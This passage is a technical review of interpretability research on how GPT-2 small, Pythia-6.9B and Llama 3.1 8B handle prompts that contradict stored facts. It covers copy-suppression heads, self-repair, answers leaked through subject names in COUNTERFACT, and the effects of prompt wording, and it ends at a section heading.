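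Something else in the residual stream therefore influences where L10H7 attends. It comes partly from the same name-mover heads, but McDougall and colleagues don't know what it represents. They doubt that it serves a separate function, because it tends to matter on the same prompts as the predicted word does. But it could still include a signal related to facts. In 39 of the 57 cases where their best reconstruction failed badly, L10H7 attended most to a capitalised word. This makes the account harder to apply to conflict prompts, where most of the competing answers are names.

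### Self-repair

Copy suppression makes it harder to measure what other components do. If a researcher removes a head that copies "John", L10H7 and L11H10 suppress "John" less, so its final logit falls by less than the copying head contributed. This is one form of self-repair, although nothing in the model detects any damage.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which an early component adds 10 to a logit and a later one subtracts 7 in response. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 10, and the difference of 7 is self-repair. The paper also finds this pattern outside attention heads, in small groups of neurons in MLP blocks. It finds that some self-repair comes from normalisation. Removing one component can shrink the vector, which reduces the number that the model divides everything else by.

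McDougall and colleagues measured how much L10H7 and L11H10 contribute to self-repair by removing the three name movers. For each later component, they calculated how much the removal changed its contribution to the gap between the logits of "John" and "Mary". A component's share of the repair is its change divided by the sum of the changes over all later components. The two suppressing heads together accounted for 39%.

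When the name movers copy "John", other heads, called backup heads, attend to "John" less. Without the name movers, the backup heads copy it themselves.

The suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. If L10H7 no longer lowers a word, that word is still a strong prediction in the stream L11H10 receives, so L11H10 suppresses it more. Up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the model's loss ran through L11H10. Removing only L10H7 would therefore probably understate its importance. Ortu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by removing both heads at once.

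The gain in factual answers from boosting both heads also doesn't show how much each contributes when unmodified. With α = 5, L10H7 lowers the prediction of "Google" much further before L11H10 reads the stream. L11H10 then has a weaker prediction to respond to, so it should pay less attention to "Google", and the intervention multiplies that reduced attention by five. The combined effect on the logits can therefore be well below five times the normal one.

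### Putting the true answer in the prompt

To decide between the two hypotheses, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one. They then scaled up attention to the stated answer in the same heads as before, two in GPT-2 small and three in Pythia-6.9B.

The share of factual answers fell steadily as α increased. GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 90% of the time at α = 5 and less than 70% at α = 10. Pythia's share was also below 70% at α = 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". But when the prompt contained the false statement, GPT-2 gave more factual answers at both α = 5 and α = 10.

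These results are hard to explain if the heads suppress only what the model represents as false. They also count against Wiegman and colleagues' description of L10H7 and L11H10 as copy regulators, because boosting such heads should have protected the true answer.

The heads might still lower every repeated token but lower false ones more, which would be a weaker version of the falsehood hypothesis. At α = 5, the boost overturned nearly half of GPT-2's answers on the false prompts and apparently far fewer on the true ones. This difference fits the weaker hypothesis, but general copy suppression could also produce it. When the prompt states the truth, copying and recall both support "Apple", which gives it a large lead over every other word. Suppose "Google" leads "Apple" by 3 logits on the false prompt, while "Apple" leads the next most likely word by 6 on the true one. Lowering the stated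 answer by 4 logits changes the answer on the first prompt but not on the second, although the suppression is equally strong.

A more informative test would compare L10H7's contribution to the logit of the stated answer on matched true and false prompts, without boosting. If the head responds to how strongly earlier layers predict a repeated word, it should usually suppress a true answer more than a false one, because recall strengthens the prediction. If it targets falsehoods, it should instead suppress the false answer more. Campregher and colleagues report the answers that the model gave under boosting, which can't show this difference in suppression.

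Some of the lost answers might be due to general damage, because multiplying attention by 10 takes the head far outside its normal range. Campregher and colleagues found that boosting random heads by a factor of up to 10 mostly left GPT-2's answers unchanged, but they ran this check on prompts with false statements. Repeating it on prompts with true statements would be useful, although answers were already being lost at α below 5, where general damage is less likely.

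Other evidence from GPT-2 also suggests that L10H7 suppresses repetition rather than falsehoods. McDougall and colleagues compared heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, the usual test for induction heads. These sequences contain no true or false statements, yet L10H7 suppressed the repetition more than any other head in the model. It also had the highest score for copy suppression in the indirect-object task, where the word it suppresses is the correct answer.

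Lv and colleagues found something similar on prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", which contain no false statement. They neutralised L10H7 and L11H10 by replacing the information about the country in their outputs with an average over many countries. In layer 10, this reduced the suppression of "France", while the probability of "Paris" rose only slightly. The two heads therefore hardly suppress the answer directly, which Lv and colleagues found intriguing. Copy suppression may explain this, because "France" is in the prompt and other heads have just carried it to the last position, whereas "Paris" is not in the prompt, so the two heads cannot attend to it. In this case suppression probably helps recall by making the model less likely to output the country's name instead of the answer.

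L10H7 is therefore best described as mainly suppressing repetition. When it favours "Apple", it does so because of what the prompt repeats. Much of its attention remains unexplained, so factual knowledge could still play a smaller role.

The case is weaker for Pythia-6.9B. McDougall and colleagues also found milder copy suppression in Pythia models, but did not work out its mechanism there. The three heads that Campregher and colleagues boosted also seem to be more specialised than L10H7. L20H18 matters for answers about places and languages but much less for organisations, and its weights promote words about places and languages. This specialisation is compatible with the true-statement test, because a head can suppress repetition for only certain kinds of words. But we can't assume that the description of L10H7 also applies to Pythia.

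### Why a model would lower its own predictions

McDougall and colleagues offer three tentative explanations for why a model would raise a word's logit in one layer only to lower it in the next. Suppression might prevent overconfidence, because making a very likely word even likelier reduces the loss only slightly if the word is right but increases it a lot if the word is wrong. It might correct early heads that copy too readily, since most words do become more likely once they have appeared in a text. Or it might be a side effect of using one matrix for embedding and unembedding, which gives the model some tendency to predict the current word again. This last explanation can't fully account for the behavior, because Pythia has separate matrices and still shows some copy suppression.

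The second explanation suggests that copying should come first in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested this order on the indirect-object task with saved versions of Pythia models. Early in training, the models prefer the repeated name, "Mary" in the example above. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, although its text prediction overall was still improving. Dahiya and Blondin traced part of this preference to a set of heads that copy the repeated name. When they changed the name these heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution moved towards the new name.

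The head that most strongly suppresses the repeated name in the finished model, L8H9, was nearly inactive at that stage, placing less than 1% of its attention on the second "Mary". That share rose to 85% a thousand steps later and 93% by the end of training. Inserting the finished head's weights into the early model moved the gap between the two names' logits 35% of the way to its final value. The same procedure moved the gap 68% of the way in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the one-billion-parameter model.

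The finished models don't depend on this head alone. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced its output with an average, the three models still chose the right name 78%, 90% and 99% of the time. They also caution that the order in which copying and suppression develop doesn't show why suppression develops. Suppression may become useful only once copying has made the wrong name likely, or the training data may cause both to develop. They didn't test whether L8H9 responds to the model's own predictions, as L10H7 does. They chose L8H9 because it helps on this task by making the wrong name less likely, whereas L10H7 makes the right name less likely.

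Some evidence also supports the overconfidence explanation. Most heads in GPT-2 small concentrate probability on fewer words, but L10H7 spreads it out more than any other head does. It also reduces the model's overconfidence, which is how far the model's stated probabilities exceed how often it is right. McDougall and colleagues warn that this may be a by-product of suppressing copies and not the reason the head exists. (One sentence in their appendix says that removing the head makes the model underconfident, but this contradicts their own chart and is presumably a slip.)

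Lv and colleagues describe a different kind of suppression. In GPT-2 small, the probability of the correct capital drops sharply in the final layer even when they neutralise L10H7 and L11H10. They attribute this to an "anti-overconfidence" mechanism with two parts. Most heads in the last layer attend to the first token of the prompt, which leads several of them to write common tokens such as "and", "a" and the full stop into the stream. The last MLP block then pushes the stream towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how often each occurs in the training text.

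To test this, Lv and colleagues stopped the heads from attending to the first token and subtracted the constant part of the MLP block's output. The probability of the correct capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. They found the drop in all the models they tested, up to the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2, and the same two changes reduced it. The evidence for the MLP block's role is weaker. They call that hypothesis anecdotal because they could compare the block's output with word frequencies only in GPT-2 models.

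Both mechanisms can make a model less confident, but they have different effects when two answers conflict. Copy suppression lowers the logit of the word the model is about to repeat, so it can put "Apple" ahead of "Google". The final-layer heads raise the logits of common words regardless of what the prompt contains. Raising the logit of "the" lowers the probabilities of "Google" and "Apple" by the same factor, so it doesn't change which one ranks higher. Lv and colleagues didn't test prompts with false statements, but on a "Redefine" prompt, switching off the final-layer effect would probably make GPT-2 small more confident in "Google", which it already ranks higher.

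## Answers hidden in the question: what replications found in the data

If GPT-2 small answers "Honda" to the prompt "Redefine: Honda Aviator is produced by Nokia. Honda Aviator is produced by", Ortu and colleagues would count this as factual recall. But "Honda" already appears twice in the prompt, as the first word of the scooter's name. A model that had learned nothing about this scooter could still give the right answer by repeating part of its name. "Microsoft Office 2007" and "Nintendo DS Lite" also contain their makers' names. When a prompt contains the correct answer, the model may be choosing between two words to copy, with no recall involved.

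### How much of the 50% comes from leaks

Campregher and colleagues split each model's 10,000 prompts by whether the true answer appears inside the subject. In GPT-2 small's set, 6,229 prompts leak and 3,771 don't. They then boosted L10H7 and L11H10, the two heads that lower the false answer. At α = 10, the setting with the most factual answers, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of the leaking prompts and on 23% of the others. Weighting the two rates by the number of prompts gives

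0.623 × 71% + 0.377 × 23% ≈ 53%

which agrees with the 5,274 factual answers they counted over the whole set. The well-known result that boosting two heads makes GPT-2 factual about half the time is therefore an average of two very different rates. Leaking prompts supply about 84% of the factual answers.

On the non-leaking prompts, the boosted model gave the false answer 32% of the time, the true answer 23%, and neither 45%. This is what one would expect from heads that suppress the copied word without promoting the fact. Once "Nokia" is suppressed, the model gives the next most likely word, which in a leaking prompt is often one that appears in the subject's name.

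The intervention also affects the two copied words differently. L10H7 normally suppresses whatever word the model is about to repeat, so it should also weaken "Honda" when other heads have made "Honda" likely. But the intervention multiplies only the head's attention to the position of "Nokia", so the suppression of "Nokia" grows tenfold while any suppression of "Honda" stays at roughly its normal strength.

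The split doesn't prove that GPT-2 copies "Honda" from the subject, because prompts about products may be easier. Most of the leaking prompts are probably about who makes a product, while many of the others are about citizenship, languages or cities. A direct test would block the last position from attending to "Honda" in the subject. Another would compare products whose names include the maker with products whose names don't, such as the Nexus One, which Google developed. Neither Campregher's team nor Dotsinski's ran such a test.

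The non-leaking prompts don't all require recall either. One is about the citizenship of Masashi Kishimoto, a manga artist. "Japan" is not in his name, but a model could guess it from the name with nothing stored about him. Some of the 23% may be guesses of this kind.

Only 2,855 of the 10,000 prompts in Pythia-6.9B's set leak the answer. Pythia again gave the true answer more often on those prompts, but the gap was smaller than GPT-2's. On the rest, boosting its three heads raised factual answers from about 30% to about 40%. Campregher and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign that Pythia recalls more facts, which is plausible for a much larger model.

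Even so, leaks probably account for much of Pythia's improvement. Ortu and colleagues reported a rise from 30% to about 50% across all prompts. If the non-leaking prompts reached only 40%, the leaking ones must have reached about 75% to produce that average. The leaking prompts would then account for nearly two-thirds of the gain, although they make up less than a third of the set. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded.

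### Prompts the models could not complete

Ortu and colleagues' filter was supposed to keep only facts that each model could complete without the false statement. When Dotsinski and colleagues checked, Pythia-6.9B gave the listed answer on 9,137 of its 10,000 prompts, but GPT-2 small did so on only 5,179. On the other 4,821, the false statement contradicted an answer that GPT-2 small would not have given anyway.

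GPT-2 small sometimes fails even when the prompt contains the maker's name. Only 3,771 of its prompts omit the name and so require knowledge, which means at least 1,050 of these failures must be on prompts that include it.

A correct completion isn't good evidence of a stored fact either. GPT-2 can complete "Honda Aviator is produced by" correctly by repeating "Honda". A working filter would therefore have kept many leaking prompts and removed many that require recall. Campregher and colleagues suggest that this explains why leaks are twice as common in GPT-2's set as in Pythia's, since a small model can answer few questions unless they leak. This explanation depends on the filter having worked, but GPT-2's set contains almost as many prompts that the model fails as prompts that it completes correctly. Some selection must still have differed between the models, because two random samples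 of 10,000 from the same pool would be very unlikely to contain 62% and 29% leaking prompts.

Dotsinski and colleagues repaired the sets by merging the two originals and filtering the result again for each model. They kept a prompt if the model completed the bare sentence correctly and then gave either the true or the false answer to the full "Redefine" prompt. The new sets have 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia-6.9B. A third set, for Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B, has 13,120. The researchers drew no new prompts from COUNTERFACT because they wanted to stay close to the original study. The repair therefore addresses the failed filter but does not remove leaks.

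On GPT-2's repaired set, boosting the two heads at α = 5 raised the number of factual answers from 304 to 2,722, or from 5% to 45% of the prompts. So the failed filter didn't create the original effect. The result also counts against the explanation that GPT-2 stopped at about half because it had no stored answer for many of the prompts. If that were the reason, removing the prompts it couldn't complete should have raised the limit, and it didn't.

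### Cars, computers and everything else

The leaks are concentrated in a few subjects. Dotsinski and colleagues ran GPT-2's original 10,000 prompts through a 26-category topic classifier from Nvidia. "Autos and Vehicles" and "Computers and Electronics" accounted for more than half of the prompts, and three categories had none. Nearly every prompt in the two large categories asks which company makes a product, and most of the product names begin with the company's name.

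The prompts also repeat subjects. One car, the Nissan Primera P12, appears in four prompts, which falsely name Douglas, Nokia, Sony and BMW as its maker. All four give away the answer, "Nissan", in the car's name, and a model that handles one of them correctly will probably handle the others too. The set therefore contains fewer independent facts than prompts.

When Dotsinski and colleagues boosted L10H7 and L11H10 at α = 5, GPT-2 still gave the false answer more often than the true one in all but three categories: the two large ones and "Internet and Telecom". They conclude that prompts from different domains activate different heads, so boosting the same two can't work in every domain.

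Leaks could produce much of this pattern even if the two heads worked the same way in every domain. At α = 10, the false answer still beat the true one by 32% to 23% across GPT-2's non-leaking prompts, although it no longer ranked first on most of them. A category with few leaks would therefore count as a failure even if the heads strongly suppressed the false answer. Dotsinski and colleagues report that the most influential heads differ only slightly in the smaller categories. They also leave open whether the cause is the leak, the topic or the kind of question. Comparing leaking and non-leaking prompts within the car and computer categories would help to decide, if they contain enough prompts without leaks.

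Dotsinski and colleagues wanted a second dataset on different topics and chose MQuAKE, which other researchers built in 2023 to test models after their stored facts had been edited. Its prompts are similar in form to COUNTERFACT's but mostly concern entertainment, sports, law and government. The team extracted 8,346 prompts, and GPT-2 small completed only about 500 correctly. After they removed prompts where the model gave neither expected answer to the "Redefine" version, 228 remained.

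Boosting had less effect on these prompts than on the original ones. The largest relative improvement came in "Computers and Electronics", where factual answers rose from two to eight, but that category contained only nine prompts. "Business and Industrial" and "Arts and Entertainment" also improved, while most other categories hardly changed. In "People and Society", the false answer became more common. Dotsinski and colleagues call these results tentative, and 228 prompts spread over many categories can't show much about any one of them. GPT-2 small's accuracy on MQuAKE is more informative. It completed about 6% of the sentences correctly, compared with 52% in the original set, which suggests that the original prompts were unusual. Part of the gap may arise because nobody had selected the MQuAKE prompts to suit GPT-2.

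Yu, Merullo and Pavlick's prompts about capitals are less exposed to this problem, because most capitals don't share a name with their country (Singapore and Mexico City are exceptions). Their finding about L15H7, the memory head that promotes geographical words, is therefore unlikely to depend on leaked answers.

### Whether the fact is stored at the subject

Ortu and colleagues infer that GPT-2 encodes the fact at the subject because the true answer has a high logit there in the early layers. Prompts whose subject contains the answer would produce the same result without any stored fact. The logit lens shows a high logit for "Honda" at the word "Honda", just as it does for the false answer where that answer appears in the prompt.

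Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the measurement by topic. They closely reproduced the original pattern with prompts about cars, but not with prompts about arts and entertainment, where neither answer had a strong logit at the subject. The arts and entertainment prompts are about facts such as a celebrity's citizenship or the language in which a film first appeared, so the subject's name seldom contains the answer. They conclude that the apparent reliance on the subject is spurious and doesn't apply to prompts without leaks.

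That is a fair criticism of the original evidence, but a weak logit-lens reading at a celebrity's name doesn't show that the fact is stored elsewhere.

Two differences from GPT-2 could explain why Pythia-6.9B had a weak reading at the subject over its whole set of prompts. Pythia's embedding and unembedding matrices are separate, so a word in the prompt may not be readable at its own position in the first layers, and far fewer of its prompts contain the answer. Pythia's result may therefore be closer to what GPT-2 would show on prompts without the answers.

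The wider account of recall has better support than this one reading. Geva and colleagues found many words related to the subject at its last position, which a single leaked name can't explain. Their blocking experiments are harder to interpret when the subject contains the answer. Blocking attention from the prompt's last position to "Honda Aviator" removes both the word "Honda" and anything the model has retrieved about the scooter, so a fall in the probability of "Honda" could reflect the loss of either copying or recall. This ambiguity doesn't arise for a subject such as "iPhone", which doesn't name its maker.

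### Heads that depend on the kind of answer

Campregher and colleagues also examined whether the same heads matter for every kind of fact. They matched the wording of each prompt to the patterns in ParaRel, the collection behind COUNTERFACT. GPT-4o then categorised the subjects and answers of each pattern, and the researchers checked the categories by hand. They computed each head's margin separately for each category of answer, such as locations, languages and organisations.

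In GPT-2 small, the margins of all six heads that Ortu and colleagues had singled out varied with the category. To see whether the subject or the answer was responsible, Campregher and colleagues compared groups of 124 prompts that differed in only one of the two. Changing the answer's category had far more effect. This is unsurprising for heads that attend to the false answer, since the subject affects them only indirectly. In every category, though, L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the fact and the four copying heads favoured the false answer.

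The differences were much larger in Pythia-6.9B. L16H17 favours the false answer when the answers are organisations and has little effect otherwise, while L19H31 does the reverse. Among the heads that favour the fact, L21H7 matters for organisations and L20H18 mainly for places and languages. L21H7's overall contribution is much smaller than L20H18's. Its weights mostly promote words about food, clothing and hobbies, which have no obvious connection with organisations.

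L24H5 favours the false answer when the answers are locations and the true one when they are languages, with little preference between the two when they are organisations. Its average margin over the whole set is only 0.03, so selecting heads by their average would miss it. But the standard deviation of its margin is 0.78, so it often matters on individual prompts. L18H10 also switches between favouring the false answer and the true one, and its average margin is 0.00.

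A head like L24H5 may have no fixed role in recall or copying. Almost all the words that its weights promote are geographical and relate to English-speaking Commonwealth countries. If the head promotes these words whenever the prompt concerns places or languages, the sign of its margin will depend on whether the true or the false answer is one of them. If the true answer is "Italy" and the false one is "Australia", promoting "Australia" looks like copying. If the true answer is "English" and the false one is "Bulgarian", promoting "English" looks like recall. This explanation is speculative. If it is right, swapping the true and false answers in the same sentence should reverse the sign of the margin, so the swap would test it.

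Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads become more specialised as models grow, but they compared only two models, which differ in architecture and training data as well as size. The prompt sets also differ, and GPT-2's contains more than twice the share of leaking prompts. They acknowledge that a proper test would use several sizes of one model family. They also didn't boost the heads separately for each category, so the differences in margins don't yet show how much each head affects the answers.

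### Restating the original claims

The claims about individual heads need the least revision because they held for both models on the repaired prompts. But they should include the qualification that the heads' margins are averages over a particular mixture of facts. In Pythia, a different mixture could give a different list of heads.

Attention still contributes more to the margin than the MLP blocks do. On GPT-2's repaired set, the attention margin peaked at about 1.3 in layers 7 and 9, while the MLP margin never exceeded about 0.7. Attention also dominated in Pythia, with smaller margins spread over more layers. But leaks may exaggerate attention's role in producing the *true* answer. When both "Nokia" and "Honda" are in the prompt, attention can carry either word to the last position without the MLP blocks retrieving anything. Pythia has fewer leaking prompts, and its MLP blocks did contribute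 more to the true answer in the final layers. Nobody has published the block margins for non-leaking prompts alone, which would show whether the number of leaks and the MLP contribution are connected.

The claim that the models encode the fact at the subject's position in early layers should apply only to GPT-2, and mainly to prompts whose subject contains the answer. The results for Pythia don't support it, even on the original data.

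Boosting the two heads in GPT-2 raises the share of true answers to about half, but calling this an improvement in factual recall is misleading. The boost makes the model less likely to copy the false answer, and the true answer it gives instead is usually a word from the subject's name. The same doubt applies to the larger gains in factual accuracy that Wiegman and colleagues obtained by boosting several heads together, unless those gains also appear on prompts that don't leak the answer.

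Ortu and colleagues found that models give the fact more often when the two answers are similar words. This finding also needs checking, because two car makers, such as Honda and Toyota, are similar words, and prompts about cars usually leak the maker's name. If the most similar tenth of the prompts contains a larger share of car prompts than the rest, leaks could produce part of the trend.

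## Changing the wording of the prompt

Besides the leaked answers, the "Redefine" prompts are peculiar because each one states a sentence and then repeats it word for word, stopping just before the last word. GPT-2 small gives the false answer on 96% of them. The model may treat "Redefine" as an instruction to accept that, for example, Google developed the iPhone, or it may simply finish a sentence it has already seen. Ortu and colleagues left the influence of prompt structure to future work, and two of the replications examined it.

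The two explanations predict opposite results. If GPT-2 is following the instruction "Redefine", replacing that word with "Fact Check" should produce many more factual answers, because the instruction to accept the false statement is gone. Turning the second sentence into a question should make little difference, since the instruction and the statement remain. If GPT-2 is finishing a repeated sentence, the first word should hardly matter, but a question should reduce copying because it removes the repetition. Dotsinski and colleagues tested both changes, expecting results that fit the repetition explanation.

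### Six opening words

They replaced "Redefine" with five alternatives in their repaired set of 6,098 GPT-2 prompts, then repeated the test with L10H7 and L11H10 boosted at α = 5. The percentages exclude the few prompts on which the model gave neither expected answer. The last column is calculated from the two percentages, as explained below.

| Opening word | Factual answers | Factual answers, heads boosted | Shift in standard deviations |
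|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 1.90% | 30.83% | 1.57 |
| Fact Check | 3.39% | 32.12% | 1.36 |
| Verify | 4.26% | 42.74% | 1.54 |
| Redefine | 4.98% | 46.15% | 1.55 |
| Validate | 6.28% | 50.16% | 1.54 |
| Assess | 6.38% | 49.13% | 1.50 |

Without the boost, GPT-2 copied the false answer more than 93% of the time after every opening word. "Fact Check" even produced fewer factual answers than "Redefine", so GPT-2 doesn't seem to follow either as an instruction.

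The opening word still has some effect. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that "Assess" and "Validate" imply doubt about the statement, while "Review" and "Fact Check" often begin the titles of articles that found evidence for a claim. "Verify" doesn't fit this explanation well, because it implies about as much doubt as "Validate" but produced slightly fewer factual answers than "Redefine". A prompt with no opening word would be a useful baseline, but neither replication reports one.

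Boosting the heads widened the gap between the best and worst opening words from about 4 percentage points to 19. Dotsinski and colleagues conclude that how well the boost works depends largely on the opening word. But the gap could also widen if the boost were equally strong for every opening word. Suppose the lead of "Google" over "Apple" follows a bell curve across prompts. Before the boost, most prompts are far from a tie, so a small difference in average lead between two opening words changes few answers. After the boost, the average prompt is close to a tie, so the same difference changes many.

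The last column uses this assumption to estimate how far the boost moved the average prompt towards the fact. The estimate is about 1.5 standard deviations for every opening word except "Fact Check", where it is a little lower. The opening word therefore seems to affect mainly how far ahead the false answer starts, rather than how well the boost works.

Campregher and colleagues tried nine openings other than "Redefine", including "Repeat", "New fact" and "Pretend the following is true". The important heads in GPT-2 favoured the same answer as before, with limited changes in strength, so their roles don't depend on the word "Redefine". The result is weaker evidence about whether the model obeys instructions, because most of these openings also present the false statement as something to accept or repeat.

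### Asking a question

For the other test, Dotsinski and colleagues kept "Redefine" and the false statement but replaced the unfinished sentence with a question:

"Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:"

A version of Google's T5 model wrote the questions. The researchers kept a question only if the model answered it correctly without the false statement and gave one of the two expected answers when the statement was included. They added more prompts from COUNTERFACT to make up for those removed, for a total of 4,329 prompts for GPT-2 small.

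GPT-2 gave the fact on 49.8% of these prompts without intervention, compared with 4.98% of the repeated sentences. Changing the wording worked about as well as boosting the two heads. This is good evidence that GPT-2 was finishing the sentence, since "Redefine" and the false statement were still in the prompt.

The size of the rise is less certain because the two sets contain different facts. The new filter probably favours facts that GPT-2 recalls reliably or can predict from the subject's name. But this selection is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because most of the questions came from the repaired sentence sets, and GPT-2 had given the fact on only 304 of its 6,098 sentences.

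Besides changing the repetition, the question specifies the kind of answer ("What company") and puts the subject near the end of the prompt. In "What company produces Honda Aviator? Answer:", the word "Honda" is only a few tokens before the answer. Dotsinski and colleagues didn't separate questions whose subject contains the answer from the others, so some of the additional factual answers may be copied from the subject.

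Fouilhé and colleagues found that wording had only a modest effect in the GPT-2 family when they tested capitals, which rarely leak. But their question still contained the phrase "the capital of Poland" from the false statement, so the rewording removed less of the repetition.

### What the 94% figure counts

When Dotsinski and colleagues boosted L10H7 and L11H10 on the question prompts, their table gives 94.02% factual answers. The calculation includes only prompts on which GPT-2 gave one of the two expected answers:

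2,751 / (2,751 + 175) = 94.02%

The model gave the fact on about 64% of the 4,329 prompts and some other word on 1,403, or almost a third. The researchers mark the figure with an asterisk and note that the number of expected answers fell, but a reader who sees only the percentage could easily think that GPT-2 had become almost perfectly factual.

The full counts also show what replaced the false answers:

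| GPT-2's answer | Repeated sentence | Repeated sentence, boosted | Question | Question, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 304 | 2,722 | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| False answer | 5,794 | 3,177 | 2,171 | 175 |
| Another word | 0 | 199 | 0 | 1,403 |

On the repeated sentences, the boost removed 2,617 false answers and added 2,418 factual ones. On the questions, it removed 1,996 false answers but added only 593 factual ones. Dotsinski and colleagues take the many answers that matched neither the fact nor the false statement in the prompt as evidence that these heads suppress copying without strengthening recall.

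The number of other words that appeared is still surprising, because GPT-2 had answered all of these questions correctly when the prompt contained no false statement. The boost may have been too strong. "Google" and "Apple" had almost equal logits on the question prompts, so a smaller increase in suppression would probably have put "Apple" ahead. A larger increase disturbs the logits of unrelated words and might also lower "Apple" if the heads' output affects the two company names similarly. Testing the questions at α = 2 would help test this explanation.

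### Questions in Pythia and Llama

For Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues compared logits instead of counting answers. On the question prompts, Pythia's average logit was higher for the fact than for the false answer, the reverse of the result on repeated sentences. Llama changed least of the three models.

The false answer's final logit fell by about 20% in GPT-2 and by less than 10% in the two larger models. Because the question doesn't change the prompt's meaning, Dotsinski and colleagues infer from this difference that larger models respond more to meaning and are less prone to blind repetition. But a percentage change in a single logit is hard to interpret, and Pythia's smaller fall was enough to reverse its average preference.

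In the capitals experiments, Pythia's sensitivity to wording grew with model size, which is also evidence against a general rule that larger models are less sensitive to wording.

### Rearranging the two sentences

Campregher and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different facts by rewording the same 10,000 GPT-2 prompts. Each of the two sentences could take one of three forms:

- Normal: "iPhone was developed by Google."
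- Consider: "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google."
- Many people know: "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by Google."

The second sentence always stopped before the answer. The table gives the number of factual answers for five of the nine combinations.

| First sentence | Second sentence | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 412 | 5,032 | 5,274 |
| Normal | Consider | 603 | 6,175 | 3,924 |
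| Consider | Normal | 2,186 | 7,651 | 5,427 |
| Consider | Consider | 45 | 2,896 | 4,481 |
| Many people know | Many people know | 10 | 2,990 | 3,297 |

Without a boost, GPT-2 recalled the fact least often when the two sentences had the same form. This was true for every form tested, whether the form of the first or the second sentence was held fixed.

All nine combinations keep the same words, such as "was developed by", immediately before the answer. An induction head that matched only the last word, "by", would have the same cue in every case, so the large differences suggest that copying also depends on how much of the earlier text matches. This could explain why the longer matching forms produced only 45 and 10 factual answers, compared with 412 for the normal form.

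A mismatch can't explain the whole grid, because the order of the two forms matters. GPT-2 gave 2,186 factual answers when only the first sentence used "Consider" and 603 when only the second did. The pronoun "It" may account for the difference. When "It" is in the first sentence, the false statement is less directly tied to "iPhone", and the second sentence still names the subject just before the model has to give its developer. When "It" is in the second, the model has to connect the pronoun with "iPhone" before it can recall "Apple". The rewording could weaken copying in the first case and recall in the second. To separate these effects, one could measure how often GPT-2 completes "Consider iPhone. It was developed by" correctly without a false statement before it.

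The best boost also depends on whether the sentences match. Among the values tested, α = 10 gave the most factual answers for all three matching pairs, and α = 5 did for all six mismatched pairs. Campregher and colleagues suggest that matching sentences make copying stronger, so overcoming it takes more suppression.

Suppose the two heads together normally lower "Google" by 1 logit. If nothing else in the model changes in response, setting α to 5 lowers it by another 4, and setting α to 10 lowers it by another 9. If "Google" leads "Apple" by 3 on a mismatched prompt, α = 5 is enough to change the answer. Raising α to 10 only adds unwanted changes to other logits, which may put an unrelated word first. If the lead is 7 on a matching prompt, α = 5 is too small and α = 10 is needed. The best α could lie between the tested values.

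The highest count in the grid, 7,651, is out of all 10,000 prompts, so it doesn't have the same problem as the 94% figure. But in more than 6,000 of those prompts, the subject's name contains the true answer, and Campregher and colleagues didn't count these prompts separately in the grid. Many of the additional factual answers could again be copied from the subject's name.

### Whether repetition explains the copying

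The two teams emphasise different parts of this evidence. Dotsinski and colleagues conclude that the original prompts artificially strengthen copying by repeating the sentence. Campregher and colleagues stress that L10H7 and L11H10 still favour the fact after rewording and that boosting them moderately still produces more factual answers. Dotsinski's team also found similar patterns of competition inside all three models when the prompts were questions.

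These conclusions are compatible because heads can keep the same roles while the strength of copying varies. L10H7 suppresses copying, so it should make "Google" less likely after a question as well as after an unfinished sentence. The conclusion about repetition is well supported for GPT-2 small, particularly by the grid, where the facts stay the same. The often quoted 96% rate of copying therefore describes a particular kind of prompt, not GPT-2's general preference for context over memory.

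GPT-2 still gave the false answer on half of the question prompts, so repetition isn't the whole cause. This may be because models can copy meaning as well as exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), switching off 32 heads that copy tokens made several models paraphrase a text instead of repeating it exactly, though Pythia-6.9B's paraphrases were much poorer than the others'. The paper distinguishes these token heads from concept heads, which copy meaning, but the separation was less clear for single-token words in Llama-2-7b. The answers in the "Redefine" experiments are all single tokens, so the two kinds of copying may be hard to separate there too.

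The evidence for repetition is much weaker in newer models. When Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the bare sentence "The capital of Poland is", Qwen3-14B preferred the memorised capital on 71% of the prompts, though it never did so after a question. This is the opposite of what Dotsinski and colleagues found in GPT-2. Qwen3-14B has had further training as an assistant, so it may treat a question after a statement as a request to answer from that statement.

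Some newer models can also follow an explicit redefinition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, using 870 ordered pairs of words. In their example, the model must complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" after an instruction that "letter" means "mouse". On average across the pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%. The sentence to complete doesn't appear earlier in the prompt, so the model wasn't finishing a repeated sentence. Reversing the definition didn't cause the same switch, so the model wasn't choosing a word just because the instruction mentioned it.

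However, the model's preference switched back to "mouse" when an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" came between the instruction and the test sentence. Such sentences had little effect when there was no instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky found the same interaction when they tested four other wordings of the instruction on 56 pairs.

Success on their task, which changes what a word means, doesn't guarantee the same behaviour on the "Redefine" prompts, which state a false fact. But that success means the result for GPT-2 small can't show whether a newer model that answers "Google" is repeating a sentence or following an instruction.

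## Newer models and heads that change sides

In GPT-2 small, two attention heads accounted for most of the suppression of copying, and boosting them raised the share of factual answers to about half. Dotsinski and colleagues looked for similar heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024 and which, like Pythia-6.9B, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They found one head that clearly favours copying and none that stands out in favour of the fact.

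### Llama 3.1 8B

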